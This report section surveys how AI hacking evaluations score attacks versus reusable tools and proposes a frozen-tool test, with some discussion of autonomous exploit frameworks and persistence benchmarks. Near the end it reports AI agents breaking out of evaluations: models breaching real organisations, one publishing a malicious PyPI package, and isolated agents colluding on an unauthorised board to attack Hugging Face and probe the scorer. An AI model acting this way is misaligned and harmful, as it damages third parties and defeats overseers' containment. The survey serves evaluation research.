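Defenders can run the same tools as attackers, often before releasing the software. A maintainer who finds a bug can fix it for everyone, while an attacker can use it only against systems that still contain it. This gives defenders an advantage as costs rise.

Böhme and Falk illustrate this with an imaginary case. Google no longer finds new bugs by running its fuzzer on 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker running the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines would find at most five more. Hardly anyone could afford that, so a defender who fuzzes thoroughly and fixes the bugs leaves very little for an attacker with the same tool to find.

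The advantage disappears if the fixes don't reach users. The same research found that finding a known bug again takes little effort, and an attacker can often skip the fuzzing, because comparing the old and new versions of the code shows which lines the developers changed and can reveal the flaw. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, says that a patch is public as soon as it is released but protects only those who have installed it.

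Google found attackers automating this comparison with a framework called exploit_agent, which it discovered on an exposed server. The framework compares popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it without a person involved. It can use several commercial and local models. The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than a laboratory experiment. But a comment in one of the files calls the framework a pilot, and Google has not said how many of the break-ins came from exploits the framework wrote.

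The time available for patching was already short. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the gap between a vulnerability's disclosure and its active exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. The totals alone can't show how much of the increase is due to AI, or how much is due to reusable tools rather than direct attacks.

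AI could help defenders by writing patches faster, but a hurried patch can make things worse. CSET warns against fixes that block one exploit without removing the underlying flaw. Attackers can study such a patch to find the flaw, then exploit it another way.

The balance between attackers and defenders probably depends more on how quickly fixes reach users than on who has the better tool. A company that runs its own cloud service can find a flaw, fix it and protect every customer the same day. The maker of a firewall or an office print server has to wait for thousands of customers to install the update, and an exploit written from the patch can keep working for months against the slowest to update.

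## What current cyber evaluations score

A reusable tool is useful in the run phase, often on software its builder never saw. To test whether a model can build one, an evaluator would have to run the tool without the model on unfamiliar software. The best-known tests of AI hacking ability instead give the model a prepared target and check whether it breaks in.

Four questions help to show what a test measures:

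- What must the model deliver?
- What earns the score?
- Does the evaluator run the product without the model?
- Does the evaluator run it on held-out targets, meaning programs that the model did not see while building the product?

A full test of tool-building would ask for a tool, run it alone and use held-out targets.

### Why most tests end with a flag or a crash

Attacks are much easier to score than tools. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for defensive work on code, describes success in an attack as "self-certifying", because a captured flag or a crash proves that the attack worked. A short script can check thousands of flags. There is no such proof that a tool works. If a scanner finds nothing in a program, the program may have no flaws or the scanner may be bad, and an evaluator has to test the scanner on programs with known flaws to tell which.

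Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* compares seven public benchmarks and notes that most such tests score the outcome of an attack, whatever the method. Cybench, a widely used capture-the-flag set, has 40 challenges from four competitions. The first human team to solve each challenge took between two minutes and 25 hours. The model gets a point for each correct flag.

CVE-Bench tests models on 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the numbering system for publicly known flaws. The model attacks a live copy of the application and succeeds by achieving any of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files or logging in as an administrator.

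Models tested on CyberGym submit an input instead of a flag. In the main version of the test, the model gets a program's source code and a description of a flaw in it, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The 1,507 tasks come from bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. The grader runs the input on the versions of the program from before and after the developers' fix. The model passes if the old version crashes and the fixed version runs normally.

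Two newer benchmarks go further. ExploitGym gives the model an input that triggers a flaw, and the model must turn it into an exploit that runs the attacker's code. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and records how many of five milestones the model reaches between touching the flawed code and taking full control. MHBench tests attacks on whole networks. The model tries to capture the most valuable data in 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each.

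AI developers also use private tests, partly because a model may have seen the answers to public ones in training. In one such test, *FrontierCyber*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers, has a model try to hack real phones, databases and web services without planting a flaw or suggesting where to look. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's set of 50 unpublished CTF challenges, which cover different stages of an attack.

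| Evaluation | What the model delivers | What earns the score | Run without the model? | Held-out targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | a flag | a match with the hidden string | no | no |
| CVE-Bench | a successful attack on a web application | any of eight outcomes | no | no |
| CyberGym | an input that triggers a flaw | a crash before the fix and none after it | yes | no |
| ExploitGym | a flag, reached through an exploit | the flag | no | no |
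| ExploitBench | files that exploit a browser flaw | the furthest milestone | yes | no |
| MHBench | captured data from a network | the number of valuable items captured | no | no |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | a security breach of a real system | a hidden flag, with separate credit for partial progress | in some challenges | no |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | a flag | the flag | no | no |

CyberGym does score a product that works without the model, an input that crashes a particular program. Anyone could feed that input to the program again and get the same crash. But the input is about as narrow as a product can be, and the grader never tries it on another program. The grader runs it on the repaired version only to confirm that it triggers the right flaw.

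ExploitBench is slightly broader because it runs the model's files against five builds of V8 with the flaw and four without. But the model has those builds while it works, so it can adjust the exploit to fit them.

In some FrontierCyber challenges, the model also has to make something that works by itself. One requires a website that takes control of the browser that opens it, and another requires a spreadsheet file that makes a program read memory it shouldn't. Irregular makes a good argument that a flaw in a popular component can affect many systems that use the component in the same way. But the model's exploit might not work on those systems, because they may run another version or have different settings. A challenge with a fixed objective on a fixed system can't test whether the exploit would work on others.

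Irregular can give a model credit for finding a real flaw or building a component of an exploit, even if the model misses the objective. Exploit developers often reuse such components, as CSET noted about browser attacks, so this scoring is more informative than checking only whether the model captured the flag. But the credit is for progress towards the objective, and Irregular doesn't describe testing the components on anything else.

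### The malware score at Google DeepMind

Rodriguez and colleagues came closer than most evaluators to asking about tools. They started from a standard seven-stage model of an attack, which runs from scouting the target to carrying out the attacker's final aim. In the second stage, weaponisation, attackers prepare the software they will use. They then studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and looked for the stages where attackers needed the most time and expertise.

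The evaluation groups the results of its 50 challenges by skill. One group, "malware development", included writing programs for attacks and building malware as infrastructure. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 30% of the time in this group.

The researchers scored this the same way as everything else, although it sounds like a measure of tool building. The model had 30 turns, with one command per turn, and succeeded if the flag appeared in a command, a command's output or the model's own text. A script that worked once by luck would therefore get the same full marks as a well-made program that an attacker could use for years.

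The framework also mentions measuring how well an AI can repeat a task across several targets. This would come closer to measuring whether it builds reusable tools, but the published results don't include it. A model could also do well on this measure by attacking each target itself, without building anything it could leave behind.

### Tests that exclude tools or make the attack longer

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to keep tools out of a test. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) has 77 bug-finding challenges from 43 open-source projects. Each comes with a prewritten fuzz harness, but the benchmark prevents the model from running a fuzzer on the harness that decides its score. The designers explain that the score would otherwise depend on how long the model was allowed to fuzz rather than how well it understood the program.

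This makes sense if the aim is to measure understanding, but it removes what makes a fuzzer useful to an operator, who benefits from every hour it runs unattended.

Scores on the established tests are nearing the maximum. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which collects published scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 93 on CVE-Bench and 83.6 on CyberGym. In the early results Yan describes, the best agents scored about 13% and 22%. A score of 93 can't rise much further, so CVE-Bench will reveal little about the next model's attacks and even less about the tools it builds.

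Evaluators have usually responded by making the attacks longer and more realistic. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a move from single tasks, such as getting past a firewall, to scenarios that link many tasks as a real intrusion would. No model had solved any of these scenarios when Irregular wrote about them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports similar efforts elsewhere. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the next benchmarks should also measure how much effort or money an attack takes.

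The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, assesses Beam with 50 CTF challenges from Irregular and calls its ability to attack systems without help "competent but clearly bounded". It also describes CyScenarioBench, which includes exploit development as one step in a single attack. The model also has to scout the target, find a flaw and continue after breaking in.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) surveys existing benchmarks and finds that they still don't cover the whole course of an attack. Longer scenarios fix this weakness, but a model can complete a scenario of any length by acting on the target step by step. The added realism therefore makes them better tests of direct attacks.

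### Giving the test to a pipeline

An evaluator can also give a benchmark to a finished pipeline, such as Microsoft's MDASH, which took CyberGym.

MHBench provides a clearer example. Existing agent frameworks failed on its simulated networks, and 47% to 90% of their commands were irrelevant to the goal. Its designers then built Incalmo, a framework that lets the main model choose among five broad actions, such as scanning the network or moving to another machine, and has specialised agents work out the commands. Other software keeps track of what the agents have learned.

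Yan reports that Claude Sonnet 4 captured valuable data in 3 of the 40 networks with the best earlier framework and in 37 with Incalmo. The designers also tested ten models on ten representative networks. Every model succeeded in six to nine of them with Incalmo, and none succeeded in any with the earlier framework. The models no longer succeeded when the designers removed the broad actions.

This is better evidence than Provos's runs that the software around a model matters, because it compares the same models on the same test with and without that software. It also shows that an ordinary attack benchmark can measure the value of an any-model pipeline. But researchers designed Incalmo. The study didn't have a model design a framework for other models to use, so it leaves open whether a model could have done the researchers' design work.

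If a model could build a well-designed attack pipeline, its own attack score would badly understate its capabilities. Sonnet 4's score of 3 out of 40 with the earlier framework doesn't show how much such a pipeline could improve its results, or those of nine other models.

### Looking for tests that score the tool

The search for exceptions used eight queries on arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, and covered papers from June 2025 to November 2026. It did not cover news sites, the wider web, the latest system cards (the safety reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish with new models), or the UK AI Security Institute's own accounts of its narrow tasks and its 32-step network range. It would have missed any test of tool-building that appears only in those sources or that a company keeps private.

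Irregular says that OpenAI and Anthropic use its evaluations to assess their models, so at least some of the results in the companies' system cards are probably scored by flags. The cards may also include other tests.

Within those limits, the search found no evaluation that prompts a model for an attack tool and then scores the tool alone on held-out targets, but it found several that do part of this.

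Some benchmarks score finished scanners. *RealVuln* (2026) tests 15 of them on 26 small Python projects that contain 676 real flaws and 120 traps, which are places where a poor scanner would raise a false alarm. The scanners include conventional rule-based ones and ones that use a language model. *HoF-Bench* (2026) accepts reports from any outside tool on eight fixed snapshots of code. Either benchmark could score a scanner that a model had written, but neither includes an instruction for a model to build one.

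Other evaluations require the model to write exploit code. *PACEbench* (2025) puts RedCode and CyberSecEval in this category. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that some studies score the model's script by its similarity to a reference script. This scoring doesn't require running the script, so a broken copy of the reference could score higher than a working exploit that takes a different approach.

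The closest test on the offensive side, *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), starts the model with limited access to a machine that someone has already compromised. The model has to set up a way to keep that access. The evaluators then cancel the original login details, stop programs, restart services and, in many tasks, restart the machine. The model doesn't know which disruptions are coming. It passes only if its work survives them and the machine's legitimate services still run properly.

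That does test something the model leaves behind, and the tasks are hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of five models run with the standard agent framework, passed 42.4% of the 203 tasks. With the usual security controls switched on, the models' success rates fell to between 5.5% and 13.3%. But each product runs only on the machine the model made it for. The test therefore measures whether the product lasts, which is a large part of what makes a tool useful, but not whether it works on other machines.

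### Defensive tools get better tests

Researchers who use models to build defensive tools nearly always run the finished tools without the model, because that is how developers would use them. The fuzz harness studies from 2025 and 2026 all do this. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026), for example, runs each generated harness for 12 hours and compares it with the existing OSS-Fuzz harness for the same code.

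These studies score a harness on the code the model wrote it for. A later release of the same library would be a held-out target.

Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, had a coding agent write input generators for seven Java libraries. The agent's generators reached more code branches than human-written ones on six of the seven, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Letting a fuzzing engine vary the inputs in response to coverage typically raised their coverage by less than 3%, whereas the human-written generators relied on this step. But the agent had read each library's source code and refined its generator against it, so the result shows how well a model can fit a tool to a known target.

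Static checkers are more promising, since a checker for one kind of mistake can scan any program in the right language. In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write queries for the analysis engine CodeQL, using 176 known vulnerabilities in 111 Java projects. A query passed if it flagged the vulnerable version of a project at the place the developers later changed and did not flag that place in the repaired version.

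QLCoder wrote a successful query for 53.4% of the vulnerabilities, but it tested each draft, for up to ten rounds, on the same two versions that decided the final result. The researchers suggest using the queries to look for similar flaws elsewhere, but their measure of success doesn't require a query to find any. KNighter did search more widely, scanning the whole Linux kernel with a checker made from a single fix, although it also used that scan to revise the checker.

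One benchmark comes close to meeting all the conditions, but for a mostly different kind of tool. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique et al., 2026) introduces LintBench, which has models write static checkers for Android apps. The model gets a short description of a programming mistake, such as starting a secure random number generator from a fixed value, which makes its output predictable. It has to write a checker that warns about the mistake, and the evaluators run the checker on test cases whose code the model never sees.

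Hiding the tests matters because a model that could read them might write a checker that recognises only those cases. Given only the description, the four models passed the tests for 30% to 65% of the 113 checkers within five attempts. When they could also see what had gone wrong and consult the documentation, they passed 57% to 85%. Showing the models what had gone wrong makes the tests only partly hidden, because a model could adjust its checker to the results of the same tests used to score it.

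LintBench has other limits as a measure of how well models build hacking tools. Only nine of its checkers concern security, and these have fewer than three tests each on average, too few to show how a checker would perform across thousands of real apps. The evaluators also ignore extra warnings unless a test includes clean code, so a checker that raises many false alarms might pass. The original checkers are part of Android's public code, which may have been in the models' training data.

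| Study | What the model delivers | What earns the score | Run without the model? | Held-out targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, CyberPersistBench | a lasting way into a machine | survival of disruptions, with the machine still working | yes | no |
| Sheng and colleagues, QuartetFuzz | a fuzz harness | working harnesses, coverage and confirmed bugs | yes | no |
| Vikram | an input generator | branches of code reached | yes | no |
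| Wang and colleagues, QLCoder | a CodeQL query | a warning before the fix and none after it | yes | no |
| Fakorede and colleagues, LintBench | a static checker | hidden tests passed | yes | partly |

Most of the defensive studies were also designed to show that a new system works, not to compare models. QuartetFuzz's results, for instance, depend on the checks its designers built around the model. LintBench is more useful for comparing models because it gives four of them the same job under the same conditions.

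### Can an attack score stand in for a tool score?

An AI developer could reasonably argue that tool-building doesn't need a separate test. Building a good hacking tool requires an understanding of vulnerabilities, which attack benchmarks measure, and programming skill, which coding benchmarks measure. On this view, a model that does well on both will build good tools.

Milner and colleagues found that models already write small programs when they solve capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. In LintBench, documentation helped models write checkers that compiled, but it didn't help them recognise the mistakes they were supposed to catch. Fakorede and colleagues found that only models with better coding ability were better at recognising those mistakes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls CTFs and similar practical tests "invaluable" for judging whether a model can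 create novel or expert attacks, an ability that overlaps with creating tools for those attacks.

A different defence is that a lack of tools isn't what holds attackers back. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides an attack into steps and estimates the chance that an attacker completes each one. It puts the chance of obtaining the necessary resources, which include exploit code, at about 100%, so it doesn't analyse that step further. This is plausible for someone who needs an exploit that is already in circulation. But a model that counts only whether an attacker has a tool leaves out how often the tool succeeds, which can differ greatly between attackers. In the cost example earlier, the tool was worth using when it succeeded on 5% of targets but not when it succeeded on 1%.

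The argument from general ability is strong for simple tools such as auto_scan, which ordinary coding agents were enough to build. A developer whose model scores 93 on CVE-Bench should assume the model can write something similar. It is much less clear that attack scores predict how well a more ambitious tool would work.

The most obvious difference between an attack and a reusable tool is generality. A tool has to handle code that its author didn't anticipate, while an attack only has to succeed once, against the target the model was given, by any trick that works. In LintBench, 87% of the checkers that compiled but failed had missed something they should have reported. The functions that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for Cai and colleagues were similarly too narrow.

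Programming skill doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar kinds of tool, either. Claude Code is a capable coding agent, but without QLCoder's additions it wrote successful queries for only 10% of the vulnerabilities. The additions were mainly help with CodeQL's syntax, a searchable store of examples and feedback from test runs. With them, the model could evidently do far better, so its weakness was partly a lack of information about a rare programming language. An evaluator would have overestimated the agent by looking only at its general coding record, or underestimated it by testing it without help.

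Correctly written tools can also differ in robustness. In CyberPersistBench, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote components correctly in 74.9% of the tasks, but passed only 42.4% when those components also had to run, survive disruptions and leave the machine intact. The largest drop came early, when the machine's own software had to accept and load the components. Similarly, Sheng and colleagues point out that a fuzz harness can compile and reach plenty of code but still produce mostly false crash reports.

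A better model doesn't necessarily produce a better tool in a given pipeline. *MASFuzzer* (2026) compared harnesses written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 on 12 libraries, fuzzing for 24 hours with each. GPT-5's harnesses covered more code in eight of the libraries, but its average advantage was only 0.16%. The fuzzing engine and the rest of the pipeline may have hidden a larger difference, and coverage is a crude measure. Still, the two models' attack scores would be of very little help in choosing between them for this job.

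These tests hardly measure maintenance. ExploitGym normally gives a model two hours, and Google DeepMind's challenges ended after 30 commands. A real tool has to keep working as its targets change, which can happen fast. Irregular warns that results from June and September aren't comparable even on the same fixed version of FrontierCyber, because flaws and techniques become public in the meantime. None of the evaluations in either table checks whether the model's product still works after an update to its target, or whether the model can repair it.

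The nearest evidence comes from ordinary programming. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave nine models finished programs with their documentation and asked them to rebuild each program from scratch. No model fully rebuilt any program, and the best passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks. The models tended to put everything in a single file, which usually makes software harder to change later. But the results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better. Many useful scanners are also far smaller than the programs in the test, and VoidLink's developer got 88,000 lines of working code from a model by planning the project carefully.

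None of the evaluations in the tables gives the model's tool to another person to use. In a direct attack, the model both writes and runs the script, so it can fix a failure within seconds and doesn't need clear instructions or sensible error messages. Someone who receives a finished tool may have no model to ask for help. The FortiGate attacker, who couldn't repair failed exploits, would have been a good test of whether other people can use a tool the model built.

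Rodriguez and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 30% of the malware development challenges but only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. This is limited evidence, since there were only 50 challenges and those in one group may have been easier. But it suggests that a model could be poor at breaking into systems and already quite useful for writing the software that attackers use. Judging such a model by its exploitation score would make it look safer than it is.

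The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that cyber benchmarks can overstate a model's ability if it trained on the answers, and understate it if evaluators fail to bring out what the model can do. Outside groups have reportedly found greater abilities in some models than the developers' own tests did, by putting better software around the model. Tool-building is especially easy to underestimate in this way because most evaluators never ask models to build a tool.

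Attack scores are therefore a reasonable guide to whether a model can build a simple tool, but a poor guide to how general, durable or usable a complicated tool would be. The evidence for this comes mostly from defensive tools and small studies. Testing the same models on both attacks and tool-building would give much better evidence, but the search found no study that did this.

### Products that escape from the test

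In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. One of the models, Mythos 5, was responsible for a malicious package on PyPI, the public index Python programmers use to install software. The package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

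Once a package is on a public index, it can run on any computer where it is installed, even if the model that wrote it is no longer running. A test that checks for a flag would show at most that the package had helped the model reach its goal. The score would be the same whether the package had run on one system or 15,000, although the number of systems matters more than the flag to an attacker or to the systems' owners.

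Agents can also pass products to each other during a test. The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In METR's view, the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

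Some of those files may have been tools that one agent wrote and others used, but the totals don't separate programs from notes. If the agents did share tools, scoring each agent by its own success could make hundreds of them look like skilled attackers because one had written a good program. The score of the agent that wrote it wouldn't stand out.

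## How tool-building could be tested

The frozen-tool test described here, which would score tools instead of attacks, is a proposal, not an existing benchmark. Researchers already use each of its parts, mostly to compare fuzzers that people wrote.

### The frozen-tool test

1. The model gets some practice programs with known bugs and a budget of time and computing power. It builds a bug-finding tool, which it can test and revise as often as the budget allows.
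2. The evaluator freezes the tool, so nobody can change it from then on.
3. The evaluator removes the model and cuts off the internet, so the tool can't call this model or any other.
4. The tool runs on held-out targets for a fixed amount of computing time.
5. The evaluator counts the known bugs it finds, then runs a standard tool and a human expert's tool under the same conditions. The expert builds from the same practice programs.

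An ordinary fuzz harness fits only one library, so it can't be tested on held-out targets. Instead, the evaluator can supply every program with a harness already attached. The model could then write an input generator for a family of file formats, or a better way of varying inputs. FuzzBench, Google's free service for comparing fuzzers, works similarly. According to *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023), researchers connect their fuzzer through a simple programming interface, and the service runs it on a shared set of programs. Static checkers aren't tied to one program, so they can be tested without supplied harnesses.

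The evaluator also has to decide how different the held-out programs should be from those used to develop the tool. A tool developed on one PNG library is more general if it also works on a PDF reader than if it only works on another PNG library, so it would make sense to include both kinds of target and report the results separately.

### A worked example

Suppose the held-out programs contain 120 known bugs. A standard fuzzer finds 30 of them, the model's tool finds 54 and the expert's tool finds 60. The model has then achieved

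(54 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 80%

of the expert's gain over the standard fuzzer. Without the subtraction, a model that handed in the standard fuzzer unchanged would score 50% (30 out of 60) for no work at all.

The score is easy to misread, because the model achieved 80% of the expert's gain but found only 45% of the bugs. The model and the expert may both have missed all of the hardest ones. The score also depends heavily on how many bugs the expert's tool finds. If that tool had found only 33, the model would have scored 800%, and each further bug the model found would have added 33 percentage points instead of about three.

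The score also doesn't show which bugs the tools found. If the 54 bugs found by the model's tool include all 30 that the standard fuzzer found, an operator with both tools still has 54. If they include only 10 of those 30, the operator has 74, and the model's tool is a much more valuable addition. The evaluator should therefore publish the overlap with the totals.

The test counts a trivial bug as much as a critical one and doesn't penalize false alarms, so a tool that gives 5,000 wrong warnings along with its 54 real bugs still scores 80%. It also doesn't measure whether anyone could exploit the bugs, how quickly the tool found them, or whether another person could use the tool.

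### Luck, time and starting inputs

Fuzzers make random choices, so two runs of the same fuzzer on the same program can produce very different results. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 papers on improving fuzzers and found problems with the experiments in every one. More than half of the papers seemed to rely on a single run of each fuzzer.

The researchers then spent more than 50,000 processor-hours on their own experiments, comparing AFL with AFLFast, a modified version. Their results on nm, a small program that lists the names in compiled code, show how easily a comparison can pick the wrong winner:

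| Comparison on nm | Crashes found by AFL | Crashes found by AFLFast |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each, empty starting file | just over 1,200 | around 800 |
| Median run after 24 hours, empty starting file | 448 | 1,239 |
| Median run after 24 hours, one valid starting file | 23 | 24 |
| Median run after 6 hours, three sample files | 0 | 4 |
| Median run after 24 hours, three sample files | 14 | 8 |

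With the three sample files, AFLFast was ahead after six hours but AFL was ahead after 24, and both differences were statistically significant. An evaluator who stopped the frozen-tool test after six hours could therefore rank two models' tools in the wrong order.

Klees and colleagues recommend runs of at least 24 hours, several sets of starting inputs, and many repeated runs (they generally used 30). They also recommend a statistical test such as the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the results from both fuzzers together and checks whether one fuzzer's results rank higher than chance would explain. On the image program gif2png, AFLFast's median was 51 crashes and AFL's was 39, but even with 30 runs of each, the difference was not statistically significant.

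Later researchers often followed this advice too loosely for it to help. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023. They found that 63% used no statistical test, and that 15% used the Mann-Whitney test with five or fewer runs, which may be too few to detect a difference. Three runs of each fuzzer are always too few. There are 20 ways to rank two groups of three results, and in two of them every result from one fuzzer beats every result from the other. If the fuzzers performed equally well, this would happen by chance 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit.

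Schloegel and colleagues recommend doing at least ten runs and using tests based on resampling instead of the Mann-Whitney test. The frozen-tool test would also need a correction for multiple comparisons because it compares three tools, and each extra comparison adds another chance of finding a difference that isn't there.

An evaluator might also want to show that a model's tool is as good as the expert's. An equivalence test is better for this than failing to find a significant difference, which could just mean there were too few runs to find one. Sheng and colleagues used an equivalence test to compare QuartetFuzz's harnesses with human-written ones. They set a margin of two percentage points in average coverage, and the test showed that the true difference was very unlikely to be larger.

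A model will write a different tool each time it builds one, which adds another source of random variation that fuzzer researchers don't usually have to deal with. Running one tool 30 times shows how much that tool's results vary, but not whether the model usually builds tools that good. The evaluator also needs to test several tools that the model built independently.

The test needs a manageable amount of computing time. Running one tool once on twelve held-out programs, for 24 hours each, takes 288 processor-hours. Ten runs of each of ten separately built tools, plus ten runs each of the standard and expert tools, would take 34,560 processor-hours. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) used 200,000 to compare seven fuzzers.

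### Which bugs to count

A fuzzer can crash a program thousands of times because of one bug. In one of Klees and colleagues' experiments, AFL's usual method of removing duplicates left 57,142 "unique" crashes, and nine fixes to the program eliminated them all. The frozen-tool test should therefore count bugs rather than crashes, which requires programs whose bugs the evaluator already knows.

Klees and colleagues suggested artificial bugs as one source, but researchers have since mostly given up on them. The best-known set, LAVA-M, has 2,265 bugs that software inserted, all of one simple type. Schloegel and colleagues report that the field now considers it flawed because the bugs are easy for a fuzzer to find and don't resemble real ones.

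Hazimeh and colleagues built Magma from real bugs instead. They studied security reports and fixes for seven widely used programs, then put 118 of the old bugs back in. Beside each, they added a small check that records whether an input reached the faulty code and whether it triggered the bug. They record separately whether the fuzzer detected the bug.

These separate counts would help explain a model's score. A tool that reaches 90 of the 120 bugs in the example but triggers only 54 often runs the buggy code with inputs that don't trigger the bug. A tool that triggers bugs without detecting them probably needs a better sanitizer.

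Magma's added checks can leak hints about where the bugs are, because a fuzzer that follows coverage may detect the extra code and steer towards it. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test device firmware, leaves its targets unmodified and identifies the bugs afterwards by replaying the fuzzer's inputs. The frozen-tool test could do the same.

*A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) points out that Magma's bugs come from past reports, some of which existing bug-finding tools may have produced. A set like this could undervalue a model-built tool that finds unusual bugs. *In the Magma chamber* (2025) relays another objection, that real bugs are so sparse in a program that counting them alone can be misleading, and that evaluators should also measure code coverage.

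FuzzBench first compared fuzzers by how much code they covered. Its main contribution is testing them under the same conditions. A typical experiment runs about ten fuzzers on 20 programs for 23 hours, with about 20 runs of each. Hazimeh and colleagues criticised FuzzBench in 2020 for ignoring bugs, since a fuzzer can cover more code without finding more bugs. By 2023 FuzzBench could also score fuzzers by the bugs they found, although *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* says it lacks descriptions of those bugs, which makes the results harder to interpret.

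Even when fuzzers are tested under the same conditions, the best one depends on the program. In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026), Honggfuzz did best on the encryption library OpenSSL and MOPT on the PDF library poppler. Schloegel and colleagues cite guidelines from 2022 that call for testing on at least ten programs, and preferably twenty. The same guidelines suggest tuning a fuzzer on some programs and scoring it on others, as in the held-out condition.

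A tool may also find bugs nobody knew about, but counting them is a poor way to score it. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 vulnerability identifiers claimed in fuzzing papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged only 43% of the bugs. Maintainers had ignored another 20%, sometimes because the project was long abandoned.

### Agents that improve themselves on a budget

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), is the closest published work on agents that improve under a fixed budget. They argue that testing a model as supplied underestimates what an attacker can do after spending a little to improve it.

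They gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct a budget of eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor, which cost less than $36. It got no help from people or stronger models. The test used 90 solvable capture-the-flag challenges from a contest for high-school students, with 54 for practice and 36 held out for the final score. Wei and colleagues tried five kinds of improvement:

- attempting each challenge repeatedly
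- allowing more rounds of commands in each attempt
- having the model revise its instructions after a failed attempt
- retraining the model on its own successful practice sessions
- having the model rewrite the agent framework's procedure, guided by scores on the practice challenges

At first, the model solved an average of 58% of the held-out challenges in a single attempt. Revising the instructions was the best method within the budget, and it raised this rate by more than 40%, which implies a success rate above 81%.

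Part of that gain comes from the scoring. The 58% is for one attempt, while for the improved figure a challenge counts as solved if any of up to 15 attempts works. Counting repeated attempts is fair when the attacker has a copy of the target and can keep trying, but not when the attacker faces a login page that locks after a few failures. Wei and colleagues assessed the two situations separately and found larger gains where the attacker can start again.

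The retraining result is more relevant to tool-building, because the work happens before the attack. Retraining on just 33 successful practice sessions improved the model's results on challenges it had not seen, and took 7.1 of the eight hours, including the final test. Training for twice as long made the model's answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

Rewriting the procedure comes closest to the frozen-tool test. The model uses practice challenges to write a reusable piece of an agent framework, which the researchers then score on held-out challenges. The rewritten procedure beat the original, though scores varied a lot between versions. But the procedure needs a model to run it, and the researchers tested it only with the model that wrote it. They also scored it by flags captured, so the result shows that a model can improve its own attacks, but not that it can build something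 useful to anyone else.

### Handing the tool to someone else

Some pipelines need a model to run but work with any model. An evaluator could test such a pipeline by replacing the strong model that built it with a weaker one and measuring how much the pipeline helps. Suppose the weaker model finds 12 bugs with a standard agent framework, 33 with the strong model's pipeline and 40 with an expert's pipeline. The strong model's pipeline then provides (33 − 12) / (40 − 12) = 75% of the improvement that the expert's pipeline does.

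Cai and colleagues' experiment had this design, with GPT-3.5 Turbo using functions written by GPT-4, but it had no human expert for comparison. Wei and colleagues could have tested it by giving their rewritten procedure to a smaller model.

The evaluator would have to stop the weaker model from editing the pipeline, or at least record its edits, because it might otherwise fix the stronger model's mistakes unnoticed. Testing several weaker models would also help, since a pipeline may happen to work better with one than with others. All of them should get the same token budget with each pipeline.

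The other variant gives the tool to novices. The evaluator would recruit people who can program a little but have no security experience, and randomly give each one the standard fuzzer, the model's tool or the expert's tool. Everyone would get the same held-out program and number of hours. The model and the expert would each have to write a manual for their tool during the build phase.

The main result would be the number of real bugs each person reports, but seeing where people get stuck would be just as useful. Some may never install the tool, and others may be unable to tell a real bug from a false alarm. The evaluator could then update the target program and see who can get the tool working again.

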